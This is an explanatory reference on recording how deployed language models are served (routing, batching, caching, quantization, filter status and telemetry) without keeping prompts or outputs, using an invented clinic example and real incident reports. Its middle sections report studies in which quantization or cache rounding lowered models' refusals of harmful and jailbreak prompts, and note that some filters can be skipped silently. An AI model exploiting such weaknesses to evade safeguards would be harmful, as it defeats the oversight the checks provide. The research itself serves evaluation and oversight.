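# Runtime evidence for deployed AI systems: recording how a model was served without keeping prompts or outputs

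## How a model is served and what a runtime record can hold

A large language model is a program that continues a text, one small piece at a time, by doing arithmetic with billions of stored numbers called *weights*. Usually a company, the *provider*, runs the model on its own machines, and a customer's software sends it a *prompt* over the internet and receives a response. Researchers mostly access a model the same way when they evaluate it, for example to measure how often it answers medical questions correctly or refuses dangerous requests, and they publish the score under the model's name.

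That name covers only part of what they tested. The *serving stack* is everything that turns a request into a response: the weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces the model can read, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), the inference software that runs the model, the hardware, the routing and the filters. A provider can change any of these without changing the name. Test scores can't establish which stack produced them either. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* that for any finite set of test questions, someone can build a second system that differs from the first in at least one component but gets the same marks on every question. A better grader doesn't help, because it would be grading the same answers.

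Runtime evidence is information gathered from a service while it runs, such as which machine handled a request, which version of the model that machine had in memory, and whether a filter checked the answer. Much of this fits in a *content-free record*, which describes how the service handled a request without including any of the input or output text. The *verifier*, who checks these records, may be the *evaluator*, who tests the service, or a third party. How much can be recorded depends on how the model is served.

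### One request from end to end

A request often goes first to a *gateway*, an intermediary that receives requests and chooses the provider, model and fallback for each. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which carries roughly 200 billion tokens a day to more than 100 models. (A *token* is a unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a word or part of one.) The gateway authenticates the caller, looks up the model named in the request, decides whether the caller may use it, fetches the vendor's credential, checks spending limits and rewrites the request in the vendor's format. For sensitive uses, it also inspects the prompt. It can then refuse to send the prompt, mask parts of it, or replace a private detail with a realistic fake and restore the real one in the response. The text the model receives may therefore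 differ from what the user typed.

When several companies host the same model, a gateway has to choose among them. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the documentation of a public gateway, describes a default rule that sends each request to a provider chosen at random, with odds that depend on recent price, speed and reliability. If the request fails, the gateway chooses again at random from the remaining providers. Follow-up requests in a conversation go to the same provider while it still has the earlier part cached. Two customers who send the same prompt in the same minute can therefore reach different companies' machines, unless both have pinned the same provider.

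At the provider, a router passes the request to a *replica*, one of several running copies of the model. A replica often runs on a group of chips, since a very large model doesn't fit on one. *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026) lists the usual ways of dividing the work: tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, and expert parallelism spreads out the specialised sub-networks that make up some models.

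Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces the next steps through the August 2025 code of vLLM, an open-source program for running models. The program turns the prompt into tokens, gives the request an identifier and puts it in a waiting queue. In prompt processing, or *prefill*, the model then reads the whole prompt, stores intermediate results for every token in it, and produces the first token of the answer. In token generation, or *decode*, it adds one token per step, reading the weights and the stored results each time. Prompt processing is limited by the hardware's arithmetic speed and generation by its memory speed. For this reason, as *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) explains, some providers run the two phases on separate replicas and send the intermediate results from one to the other, so one answer can involve two replicas.

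Reading all of a model's weights to produce one token wastes most of a chip's capacity. *GAUSS*, a Microsoft report on predicting the speed of model-serving systems (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), describes the standard remedy, *continuous batching*. The engine advances many users' requests together, and after any step a finished request can leave the batch and a waiting one can join. Both a request's place in the batch and the requests it shares the batch with may therefore change while the model is still writing the answer.

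A *prefix cache* saves work of a different sort. It holds the intermediate results for the opening of a prompt, and the engine reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way, as happens constantly when thousands of users share one long system prompt. In vLLM the engine cuts the prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and computes a fingerprint for each block from its tokens and from the fingerprint of the block before. A match therefore means that everything up to that point is identical. Operators can mix an extra value, a *cache salt*, into the first fingerprint, so that only requests carrying the same salt can reuse the results. This decides who shares a cache with whom. The saving is easy to compute. If a prompt has *s* tokens, the cache already covers the first *c*, and the engine works through prompts in chunks of Δ tokens, Bharadwaj and colleagues give the number of chunks still to do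 as

n = ⌈(s − c) / Δ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With chunks of 512, a prompt of 1,912 tokens takes four chunks from scratch and one if the first 1,536 tokens are in the cache.

*Quantization* stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, using fewer bits per number. This saves memory and speeds up generation but sometimes reduces accuracy. OpenRouter lets customers filter providers by precision, from 32 bits per number down to 4, and one of the options is "unknown". Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a quantized model keeps its name even though its numerical behaviour has changed.

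Last, the answer may pass through an output filter, which can block it, rewrite it or make the model try again. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the whole service can therefore behave substantially differently from the model in isolation. The gateway then returns the answer to the user and records the information it has about the request. PayPal first kept its usage records in an in-memory queue and lost some without noticing, for instance when a client disconnected early. It now writes them to the proxy's access log, which gets an entry even when a request breaks off halfway or the gateway refuses it.

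### Serving topology and protection state

This reference uses two terms that are not standard vocabulary. *Serving topology* is the path a request takes through gateway, provider, region, replica and hardware, and how the operators split, batch and cache the work. *Protection state* is which safeguards (filters, monitors, isolation, memory encryption) were configured, loaded and actually run for a request. The two overlap a little. For example, a cache reserved for one customer is part of the serving topology and also a form of isolation.

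No single party sees a whole topology. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the security of model services, divides a service into five layers. In an ordinary public service, the provider controls the model, the inference software and the interface, while the application developer controls how the prompt is assembled. If customers reach the model through a reseller or gateway, they can't verify which model is behind it without an additional mechanism. Operators can also change behaviour without changing the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus name the gateway's routing rules, the deployment rules that send traffic to different model versions, and the inference engine, whose low-level routines can alter numerical results.

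Protection state has three levels. A safeguard is *configured* when it is switched on in the settings. It is *loaded* when the running software holds a known version of it in memory. It has *run for this request* when it has examined this text and reached a result.

The first gap arises during ordinary administration. At PayPal, administrators save a new policy centrally, and the machines that handle traffic fetch it. If the update fails, those machines keep using the last good version, so the management interface shows the saved and enforced versions separately. Someone who read only the saved version after a failed update would be wrong about which policy was being enforced.

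The gap between loaded and run is easier to miss. Model Armor, a filtering service from Google Cloud, reports whether any filter found a match and, in a separate field, whether all, some or none of the filters executed. A filter can drop out because of a server error or a permission problem. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* points out that Google documents that its Vertex platform may skip the screening and continue when Model Armor is unavailable, so an unblocked answer may not have been screened. PayPal made the opposite choice for its data-protection checks, and its gateway doesn't send the request if a check can't finish. Whether "loaded" is good evidence of "run" depends a great deal on which of these rules the operator chose.

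*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for safeguards that read a model's internal activity while it generates text. When requests share a batch, the optimisations that make the engine fast can keep such a check from running. The model may also finish its answer before the check is due. The system therefore distinguishes three outcomes for every request: the evaluation completed, the request never reached it, or it failed because evidence was missing. A log that held only "no problem found" would not distinguish these outcomes.

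### Why leave the text out

An evaluator with every prompt and response could answer more questions than one with only records of handling, but there are good reasons not to keep the text. Zhou and colleagues note from an analysis of real conversations that people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. Removing names isn't enough to protect them, because language models can infer attributes such as location and income from ordinary writing. Prompts can also contain business secrets. Developers increasingly treat their system prompts as intellectual property, and a prompt may include whole internal documents.

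Every stored copy of prompts and outputs is also one more that someone could steal or that a court or an authority could demand. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default and for longer where the law requires it. An evaluator who collected the same text could face the same demands. A clinic or a bank that would never share its conversations might agree to share the times, versions and filter results.

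OpenRouter already stores metadata such as token counts and latency for each request. It keeps no prompts or responses unless the customer opts in or an exception applies, such as material that its screening flags as possible child sexual abuse. Because of such exceptions, a claim not to store prompts rarely holds for every request. Software may also read the text even if the record doesn't include it. PayPal's metrics service, for example, receives a copy of each message, calculates metrics from it and discards the content. Those metrics can still reveal something about the message, as a later section explains.

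### Hashes, commitments, attestations and receipts

Records are only as good as the means of checking them, and four of these will recur.

A *hash* is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. If a provider publishes the hash of a weights file, anyone with a copy can confirm that it's the same file. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that the hash authenticates the file but contains no information about how someone produced it.

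A *commitment* is a published value that fixes data now so that someone can reveal and check them later. Suppose an evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret until the test is over and then prove that it didn't swap them. On Monday it publishes a single hash of the questions and a long random number combined. On Friday it releases the questions and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Without the random number, an outsider could hash likely questions until one matched.

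In *attestation*, a machine's hardware signs a statement of which software started. Some chips offer a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware takes a fingerprint of it and signs the statement. A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's. Zhou and colleagues note that customers can neither turn on attestation nor verify it unless the provider gives them access.

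A *receipt* is a signed record of how one request was handled. The signature ties the record to its signer and exposes later edits, but it doesn't make the contents true. A provider can still sign a receipt that names the wrong model. Much of the interest in attestation comes from the hope that the signing could be done by software the provider can't quietly alter.

### A record from an invented clinic

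The following case is invented, and so is every value in it. A clinic uses a language model to summarise patients' messages before appointments. It reaches the model through a gateway that can use either of two providers, A and B. An evaluator writes 400 test messages, sends them through the same gateway, and receives a content-free record for each. One of them looks like this:

| Field | Entry | Who can supply it |
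|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 November 2026, 09:42:06 UTC | Gateway |
| Model snapshot | October release, with a hash of the weights | Provider |
| Gateway route | Provider A overloaded; fallback to provider B | Gateway |
| Replica | B-031 | Provider |
| Hardware | Eight chips, tensor parallelism | Provider |
| Precision | 8-bit | Provider |
| Cache scope | This clinic only | Provider |
| Filter version | Output filter 5.2 | Provider |
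| Filter outcome | Completed, no match | Provider |
| Token counts | 1,912 in (1,536 from cache), 240 out | Both |

The third column matters as much as the second. For each real request, PayPal's gateway records the time, the caller, the model requested and the model it resolved to, the vendor, the token counts, the cost and the outcome. The record has no field for replica, chip or precision, which are on the vendor's side. A record like the clinic's needs entries from two parties and some way of matching them, such as an identifier that the gateway generates. Both would probably use one of the common telemetry formats.

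The snapshot and the precision narrow down which system answered much better than a model's name would. But the stack that Su and colleagues describe also includes the system prompt, the tools the model can call, the documents it can search and the software that edits its output, and none of these is among the ten fields. If the clinic's supplier rewrote the system prompt overnight, the record would look the same the next morning, apart perhaps from the token counts.

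The path is the best-documented part. The request went to the gateway, failed at provider A, and was then served by a particular replica at provider B, which reused results from the clinic's own earlier traffic. The evaluator might have assumed that it was testing provider A throughout. But its only evidence of the fallback is the gateway's report, and its only evidence of what happened afterward is provider B's.

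For protections, "completed, no match" is much more useful than "no match" because it shows that the filter ran. If the filter has since changed, the version number lets the evaluator ask whether the new version would have given the same result. The record covers only that filter, so it doesn't show whether the gateway screened the incoming prompt or whether provider B encrypted the memory the request passed through.

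A single record can't show whether other users get the same service. Suppose 344 of the evaluator's 400 requests went to provider A, which runs the model at 16-bit precision, and 56 went to provider B, which runs it at 8-bit. The records contain no message text, so the clinic can share those of its own patients' messages from the same week. Of those 5,000 messages, 2,900 went to provider B, because the clinic is busiest in the mornings, when provider A is overloaded. The evaluator's score therefore comes mostly from the 16-bit version, which the patients got less than half the time.

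## Do serving conditions change evaluation results?

Most of the invented clinic's test messages went to provider A, and most of its patients' messages went to provider B. This is a problem for the evaluator only if the two providers' serving conditions lead to different answers. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers measured such differences, usually by sending the same prompts under two conditions and counting how many answers changed. Batching changed a fraction of a percent of answers. Quantization sometimes changed refusal rates by tens of percentage points, and one experimental change to the cache made every answer in a test wrong. Providers have also reported faults in their own services, including some that their evaluations had missed.

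### How batching alters the arithmetic

The same prompt can produce different answers even at *temperature 0*, where a model always picks the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

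The cause is rounding, because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, losing the 3.4. The order of the additions can therefore affect the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Running a model involves many long sums, and low-level routines called *kernels* decide how to divide them among a chip's cores. In a large batch, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split one sum across several cores and combine the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it produces exactly the same output. But the batch size depends on how many other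 people are using the server, which a user can't see.

Caching can have a similar effect. Some kernels sum over cached and new tokens separately, in blocks. With blocks of 32, a prompt with 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones takes five blocks, while the same 128 tokens processed from scratch take four. The block boundaries differ, so rounding happens at different points in the sum.

These differences are tiny and matter only when two candidate tokens are almost tied. But once the model picks one, everything it writes next builds on that choice. Refusals are an obvious place to check for problems because refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, as Kaya (2026) notes from earlier research in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

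Thinking Machines also wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. The kernels were slower in a test on a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions.

### Four studies of batching and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) brings together four studies of whether this variation affects refusals. Each compares the labels that the same prompt receives under different batch conditions at temperature 0. The safety prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse) and questions that test for bias. The capability prompts, which test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, are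 a control. If batching only changes the output at random, safety and capability labels should change about equally often.

Kadadekar ran three small models, of 1 to 3 billion weights, at batch sizes from 1 to 32 and scored 31,410 answers automatically. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. A smaller repeat on prompts enriched for sensitive cases gave 1.68% and 0.42%. A reviewer then read 63 of the changed answers and found only 17 real changes in behaviour, so the results no longer pointed to a specific weakness in refusals. In most of the others, the scorer had mislabelled a harmless difference, such as a model refusing both times in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, or roughly one answer in 600. This figure is approximate because only one person reviewed the answers, but it seems unlikely that a second reviewer would find a large effect.

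The gap between safety and capability disappeared when the study was extended to 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the method of safety training didn't predict which models would be fragile. More answers changed from complying to refusing (159) than from refusing to complying (81).

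Output instability, meaning how often batching changed a model's text at all, was the best predictor of the rate of safety changes, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a label can't change unless the text does. Instability is still useful for screening, since comparing texts takes much less work than judging them. The label changes came from automatic scoring, and when the reviewer checked such changes in the local test, nearly three-quarters were spurious. The 2.39% for the most fragile model is therefore probably too high.

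Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which requests share a batch, which would let one customer's traffic affect another's answers. Five mixtures in batches of eight, with 14,250 records, produced no overall effect. But the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 4.7 percentage points, about thirty times the corrected rate from the local test, so it rules out a large effect but not a small one. Of the 31 answers that changed direction, 28 moved toward complying with a harmful request, which Kadadekar considers worth watching but too few to act on.

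Even on a server under the experimenter's control, Kadadekar could confirm from the scheduler only 22.1% of the time that requests meant to share a batch had done so. An evaluator using a model through a public interface does not know whether requests shared a batch.

Kadadekar took 55 answers whose labels had changed in the local test and reran them on the same type of chip, once with ordinary vLLM and once with its batch-invariant kernels. Ordinary vLLM changed 22 labels, while the batch-invariant kernels changed no labels or text. The 22 out of 55 isn't an estimate of how often labels change for ordinary prompts, because Kadadekar chose answers whose labels had already changed. The comparison does link the changes to the kernels, at least for three small models on one version of vLLM. Very large models that providers split across many chips could have other sources of variation.

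These numbers are small compared with the errors an evaluator's own settings can cause. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one that stopped a model's output at the first line break. One model produced a line break while still reasoning, so its output was cut off before it answered. Correcting the setting and the handling of the model's reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points.

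### Quantization has a much larger effect

Kadadekar recommends that operators check quantization before batching, and a second audit by the same researcher shows why. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format. People who quantize a model often check only that the smaller copy still writes well. In nine of the combinations, writing quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a 4-bit copy of the smallest Llama 3.2 model.

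The method of rounding mattered more than the number of bits. AWQ and GPTQ, two popular ways of making 4-bit copies, accounted for seven of the nine but only 11 of the 51 combinations. Copies in GGUF, a file format common on personal computers, did much better. From 8 bits down to the usual 4-bit version, their refusal rates never changed by more than 2.73 points, as measured by an automatic judge.

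Kaya looked for the reason in three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, comparing each 16-bit original with a 4-bit copy and an 8-bit copy. The 8-bit copy should behave almost exactly like the original. But when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. The overall rate of harmful replies still moved by at most about one percentage point, because the changes in each direction cancelled out. Counting changed answers is therefore a poor way to tell whether a copy behaves worse, and comparing the overall rates is a better one.

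Two of the three models produced harmful responses at different rates when run as 4-bit copies, but the rates moved in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts in its original form and 34.8% as a 4-bit copy, though the copy also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks. When given the opening of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time in its original form and 24.2% as a 4-bit copy. Based on human labels, that increase was 19 points, with a wide margin of error. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

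Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. Shuffled or random errors as large as the real rounding error moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but these shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated effect. The shift comes from the particular pattern of rounding. A 4-bit copy in the usual GGUF version shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. The precision field in the clinic's record would have to name the exact build, because 4-bit copies can behave quite differently.

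Averages over models can hide the effects of serving conditions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports how often small models wrongly refuse safe requests. The pooled rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but one model's rate rose by 22.4 points and another's fell by 15.2. No change at 8 bits was significant, and the largest was 3.6 points.

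Providers can round the KV cache, the stored results from prompt processing, as well as the weights, because it also takes up a lot of memory. An "8-bit" label for the weights doesn't cover the cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts after researchers rounded only the cache. At 4 bits, Mixtral-8x7B refused 38.4% of the prompts, slightly more than its usual 37.5%. But it complied with 15.8% of the prompts it had previously refused, and the overall rate didn't show this because it had also started refusing others. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate barely changed at 4 bits but fell from 72.8% to 13.4% at 2 bits.

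The clinic's providers run 16-bit and 8-bit versions. In all three measurements of 8-bit weights, refusal rates changed by only a few points. Those measurements used models far smaller than the ones most providers sell, so the clinic can't assume the change would be as small for the models it uses.

### When the attention memory itself is replaced

In *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention memory of a large model, DeepSeek-V4, with an experimental compressed version, a more drastic change than rounding. They tested it under different serving arrangements, each time hiding a code in a long document and asking the model to find it. In one arrangement, separate machines processed the prompt and generated the tokens. This test was strict because the generating machine could find the code only if the other machine's memory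 had arrived intact.

The model found every code with the ordinary memory (a score of 1.000) and none with the replacement (0.000). The transfer software had moved the bytes according to the old layout, but the new format used a different one, so the generating machine received data it couldn't interpret correctly. There were no transport or server errors, so a monitoring screen would have shown a healthy service.

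In another run, the model scored 0.917 after a load of 32 requests, and its wrong answer was the code from another request's document. The software had reused a cache slot that still held the previous request's data. For a clinic, this would be worse than an ordinary wrong answer, because one patient's details could end up in another patient's summary.

Wei and colleagues present this as a prototype, tested on a small scale with one model and one version of the serving software. They began the work because of a real failure on 25 June 2026, when silent corruption in a layered cache took down the traffic of AI agents on one of their production machines. The cache was structurally valid and the model kept generating text, so the only symptom was that the agents completed fewer tasks. The usual measurements of serving software, such as speed, memory use and cache reuse, don't cover whether the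 stored data are still correct.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The best-documented case from a large commercial service is in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time, and stated that it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

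The largest was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's router sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and ordinary short requests got worse answers there. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The share was much smaller on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

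A second bug, on Google's chips, corrupted some outputs. A wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The third bug was in the compiler, the software that translates the model's code for those same chips. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround had been hiding it since December 2024. Kadadekar's figures describe batching when everything works as designed, but this bug shows that batch size can also affect whether a fault appears.

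Anthropic's evaluations didn't catch the degradation that users were reporting. Before each release, the company ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on a small group of users. Anthropic says this wasn't enough because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be right. The company's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly ones users haven't reported, so engineers couldn't easily look at the failures they needed to reproduce.

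This is a good argument for content-free records. Nobody had to read a conversation to find the routing error, because a list of each request's token count and server type would have shown short requests arriving at long-context machines. The compiler bug would have been harder to find, though the chip type and software version would at least have narrowed the search. A record of the route would not have contained the misplaced Thai words, which were in the text.

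### The chance of missing a routing fault

Suppose that a router sends a share *p* of requests to the wrong server, independently each time. An evaluator who sends *n* requests misses the fault entirely with probability

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

In Anthropic's worst hour, *p* was 0.16, so an evaluator sending 20 requests would have a 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, chance of missing the fault. During the weeks when *p* was 0.008, that chance would be 0.992²⁰, or about 85%. To have a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once, the evaluator would need 18 requests in the first case and 373 in the second. At the 0.18% peak on Amazon's platform, the evaluator would need 1,663.

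But the requests weren't independent. Anthropic's routing was *sticky*, meaning that follow-up messages were likely to go to the server that had handled the earlier ones. If a conversation never changes server, an evaluator who sends all 20 requests in one conversation samples only one server and misses the fault 84% of the time. Spreading the requests over five conversations reduces this to 42%. If a router assigns servers by account or location, one evaluator might never encounter the fault, however many requests they send, while some customers encounter it every day. This probably partly explains why, in August 2025, some users reported serious problems and others saw nothing unusual.

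An evaluator can also encounter a serving fault without noticing it. Suppose 64 of an evaluator's 400 questions (16%) go to the wrong servers, and the model gets 80% right on the proper servers and 60% on the wrong ones. The overall score is 76.8%. The ordinary sampling error on 400 questions is about 2 points, so few people would worry about a 3.2-point drop. If the records included the server type, the evaluator could compare the two groups directly. The 20-point gap would be about three times its sampling error and hard to overlook.

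### Similar incidents in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another run of complaints, in the spring of 2026, which had three causes. Two were deliberate changes. Anthropic lowered the default for how long the model reasons and added an instruction to write less. The third was a bug. To save money when people returned to old sessions, Anthropic began clearing Claude's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to do this once but did it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and finding the cause took over a week.

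An ordinary evaluation could have missed these faults for two reasons. They were in Claude Code and two related products, while evaluators usually test Anthropic's direct interface for developers, which worked normally. Also, a test that sends its questions one after another never leaves a session idle for an hour. Anthropic reports that at first neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

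*Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026), drawing on the news site Decrypt, reports that Claude Fable 5's score on a debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after Anthropic restored access to the model. In July 2026, many people concluded from the score that the model had got worse, but only three of the twelve tasks had reached it. A new safety classifier had sent the other nine to a different model, and the benchmark counted each of those as zero.

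Anthropic's help page explains that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so the same question can go to Fable or to a fallback model depending on what comes with it. An article from DeepLearning.AI, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, adds that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score taken with them in place may no longer apply after a change. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, for requests to do with building advanced language models, Anthropic would make fallbacks visible and have its developer interface return a reason. A benchmark that saved this information could report separate results for each model that answered.

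### Which fields are worth recording

Operators already use records like these for their own investigations. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes how the team behind the coding assistant Codex investigated user complaints. The team looked for links between user retention and features of each request, including the serving cluster, hardware, software version and time of day, all of which can be recorded without keeping prompts. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware.

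The measurements and incidents suggest some priorities for an evaluator who has to choose which fields to ask a provider for:

| Field | Reason to record it | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answered, and the reason for any fallback | Nine of 12 benchmark tasks went to a different model | Every request |
| Server type, chip type and replica | Up to 16% of requests went to the wrong servers; two bugs affected only Google's chips | Every request |
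| Conversation or routing identifier | Sticky routing makes 20 requests count as one | Every request |
| Exact build of the weights | 4-bit copies range from almost no change in refusals to a 68-point drop | Every request, if providers mix builds |
| Cache format and precision; whether prompt processing and generation ran separately | A score went from 1.000 to 0.000 without an error | Once per deployment, and after each change |
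| Engine version and kernel setting | Batch-invariant kernels removed all 22 label changes | Once per deployment, and after each change |
| Batch size and cached tokens | Real changes in refusals of about 0.16% from batching | If cheap |
| Other requests in the batch | No overall effect found, with a test too coarse to see a small one | Not yet justified |

Most measured effects of batching are small enough for an evaluator to treat as noise, provided the test is large and compares rates. Batch size and kernel setting matter much more to someone who needs the same answer twice, for example to check a provider's work by running a request again.

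The priorities also depend on the purpose of the evaluation. If the evaluator wants to know whether a model ever gives a particular dangerous answer, one changed refusal in 600 could matter, and a service with millions of users would produce many of them. An evaluator measuring how well a model summarises patients' messages can ignore a change that rare and should instead find out which machines process those messages.

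## Self-reported records: telemetry and component manifests

The clinic's own software, the gateway and the providers record the clinic's requests. Each record comes from a party that runs or pays for the service it describes, so an evaluator has to decide how far to trust it.

*Telemetry* is data that a running system sends out about its own operation, usually one record per request. A *manifest* lists a deployment's components, with a version or hash for each. In the clinic's case, telemetry would show that a message went to provider B at 09:42, and a manifest would show that the clinic's supplier had rewritten the system prompt the night before.

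### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for telemetry, so that monitoring tools from different companies can read the same records. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for a call to a generative model and gives each one a requirement level. The main ones are:

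| Requirement level | Fields for a call to a model |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; provider |
| Required where it applies | Model requested; conversation identifier; type of error; output format |
| Recommended | Model that responded; response identifier; reason the model stopped; tokens in and out; tokens read from and written to a cache; temperature, length limit and stop sequences; server address |
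| Opt-in | Input messages; output messages; system instructions; tool definitions |

Software that follows the conventions normally fills in the first three rows and leaves the last one empty unless its user switches it on. OpenTelemetry's reasons include privacy and the cost of storing so much text. A company that wants the text can put it in the span, but for production OpenTelemetry suggests storing it separately and putting only a reference in the span. The name of a tool is likewise recommended, while its arguments and results are opt-in, so a default span already leaves out content.

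Telemetry can also settle some of the questions from the last section. The span has one field for the model requested and another for the model that responded, so anyone running a benchmark who saved both might have noticed that a fallback model had answered nine of its twelve tasks. The span also records stop sequences, which are strings that make the model stop writing. For the cybersecurity benchmark that cut answers off at the first line break, anyone who looked at the spans could have found a line break in that field, next to suspiciously low counts of output tokens. Cached tokens count toward the input total, as they do in the clinic's record.

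These are *client* spans, which the caller's software writes, often with little information about the system that answered. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the software may record "openai" as the provider when another company is running the model. OpenTelemetry acknowledges this and asks only that the provider be recorded to the software's best knowledge. It suggests using the model names and server address to identify the system that answered, but if the request goes through a gateway, the caller may have only the gateway's address.

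Some requests may leave no span. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of spans to save storage, and some choose the sample when the call begins. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software should supply the provider, requested model and server address at that point, because the choice may depend on them. The model that will answer isn't known yet, so a system that chooses this early can't deliberately keep fallbacks. If it kept one span in ten, the evaluator would have records for only about six of the 56 test messages that went to provider B.

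### What the conventions leave out

The conventions still have "Development" status, so their fields can change. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release as of 21 August. Software written for older versions should keep using those versions by default, and some older records label the provider as the "system". An evaluator who combines records from a clinic, a gateway and two providers has to know which version each source used.

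OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* reference page lists 50 attributes, and every current entry now points to the new repository. A few are recent, such as the number of tokens a model used for reasoning and the time until the first part of an answer arrived. None of the 50 covers the replica, hardware, numerical precision or safeguards. The new repository may add such attributes, since it can now change independently of the rest of OpenTelemetry.

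Of the ten fields in the clinic's record, a span would therefore contain the time and the token counts. It would name the model but not include a hash of the weights, and it might include an address that hints at the route. It would not record the replica, hardware, precision, cache scope, filter version or filter outcome. Only the provider can supply these six, so a convention for callers was unlikely to include them.

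OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* adds two fields that come closer to a configuration record for OpenAI's models. One is the service tier that handled the request. The other is a *system fingerprint*, a short code such as fp_44709d6fcb for tracking changes in the environment behind the model. If the code changes, the evaluator knows that something in that environment changed but not what. An unchanged code is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the conventions don't define which changes should produce a new one.

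Companies have begun to add their own fields for safeguards. Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans* describes spans for individual safeguard checks and warns that the field names may change.

### PayPal's usage records

A gateway can record more than its callers can. PayPal's gateway keeps one usage record for every request, and three programs contribute to it, according to Sasidharan and colleagues. Envoy, the open-source proxy that forwards traffic, supplies the request identifier, the timing, the status and the name of the server group that received the request. A separate control service adds details of the caller and the model. A filter inside Envoy counts the tokens as the answer streams through, and the control service then calculates the cost.

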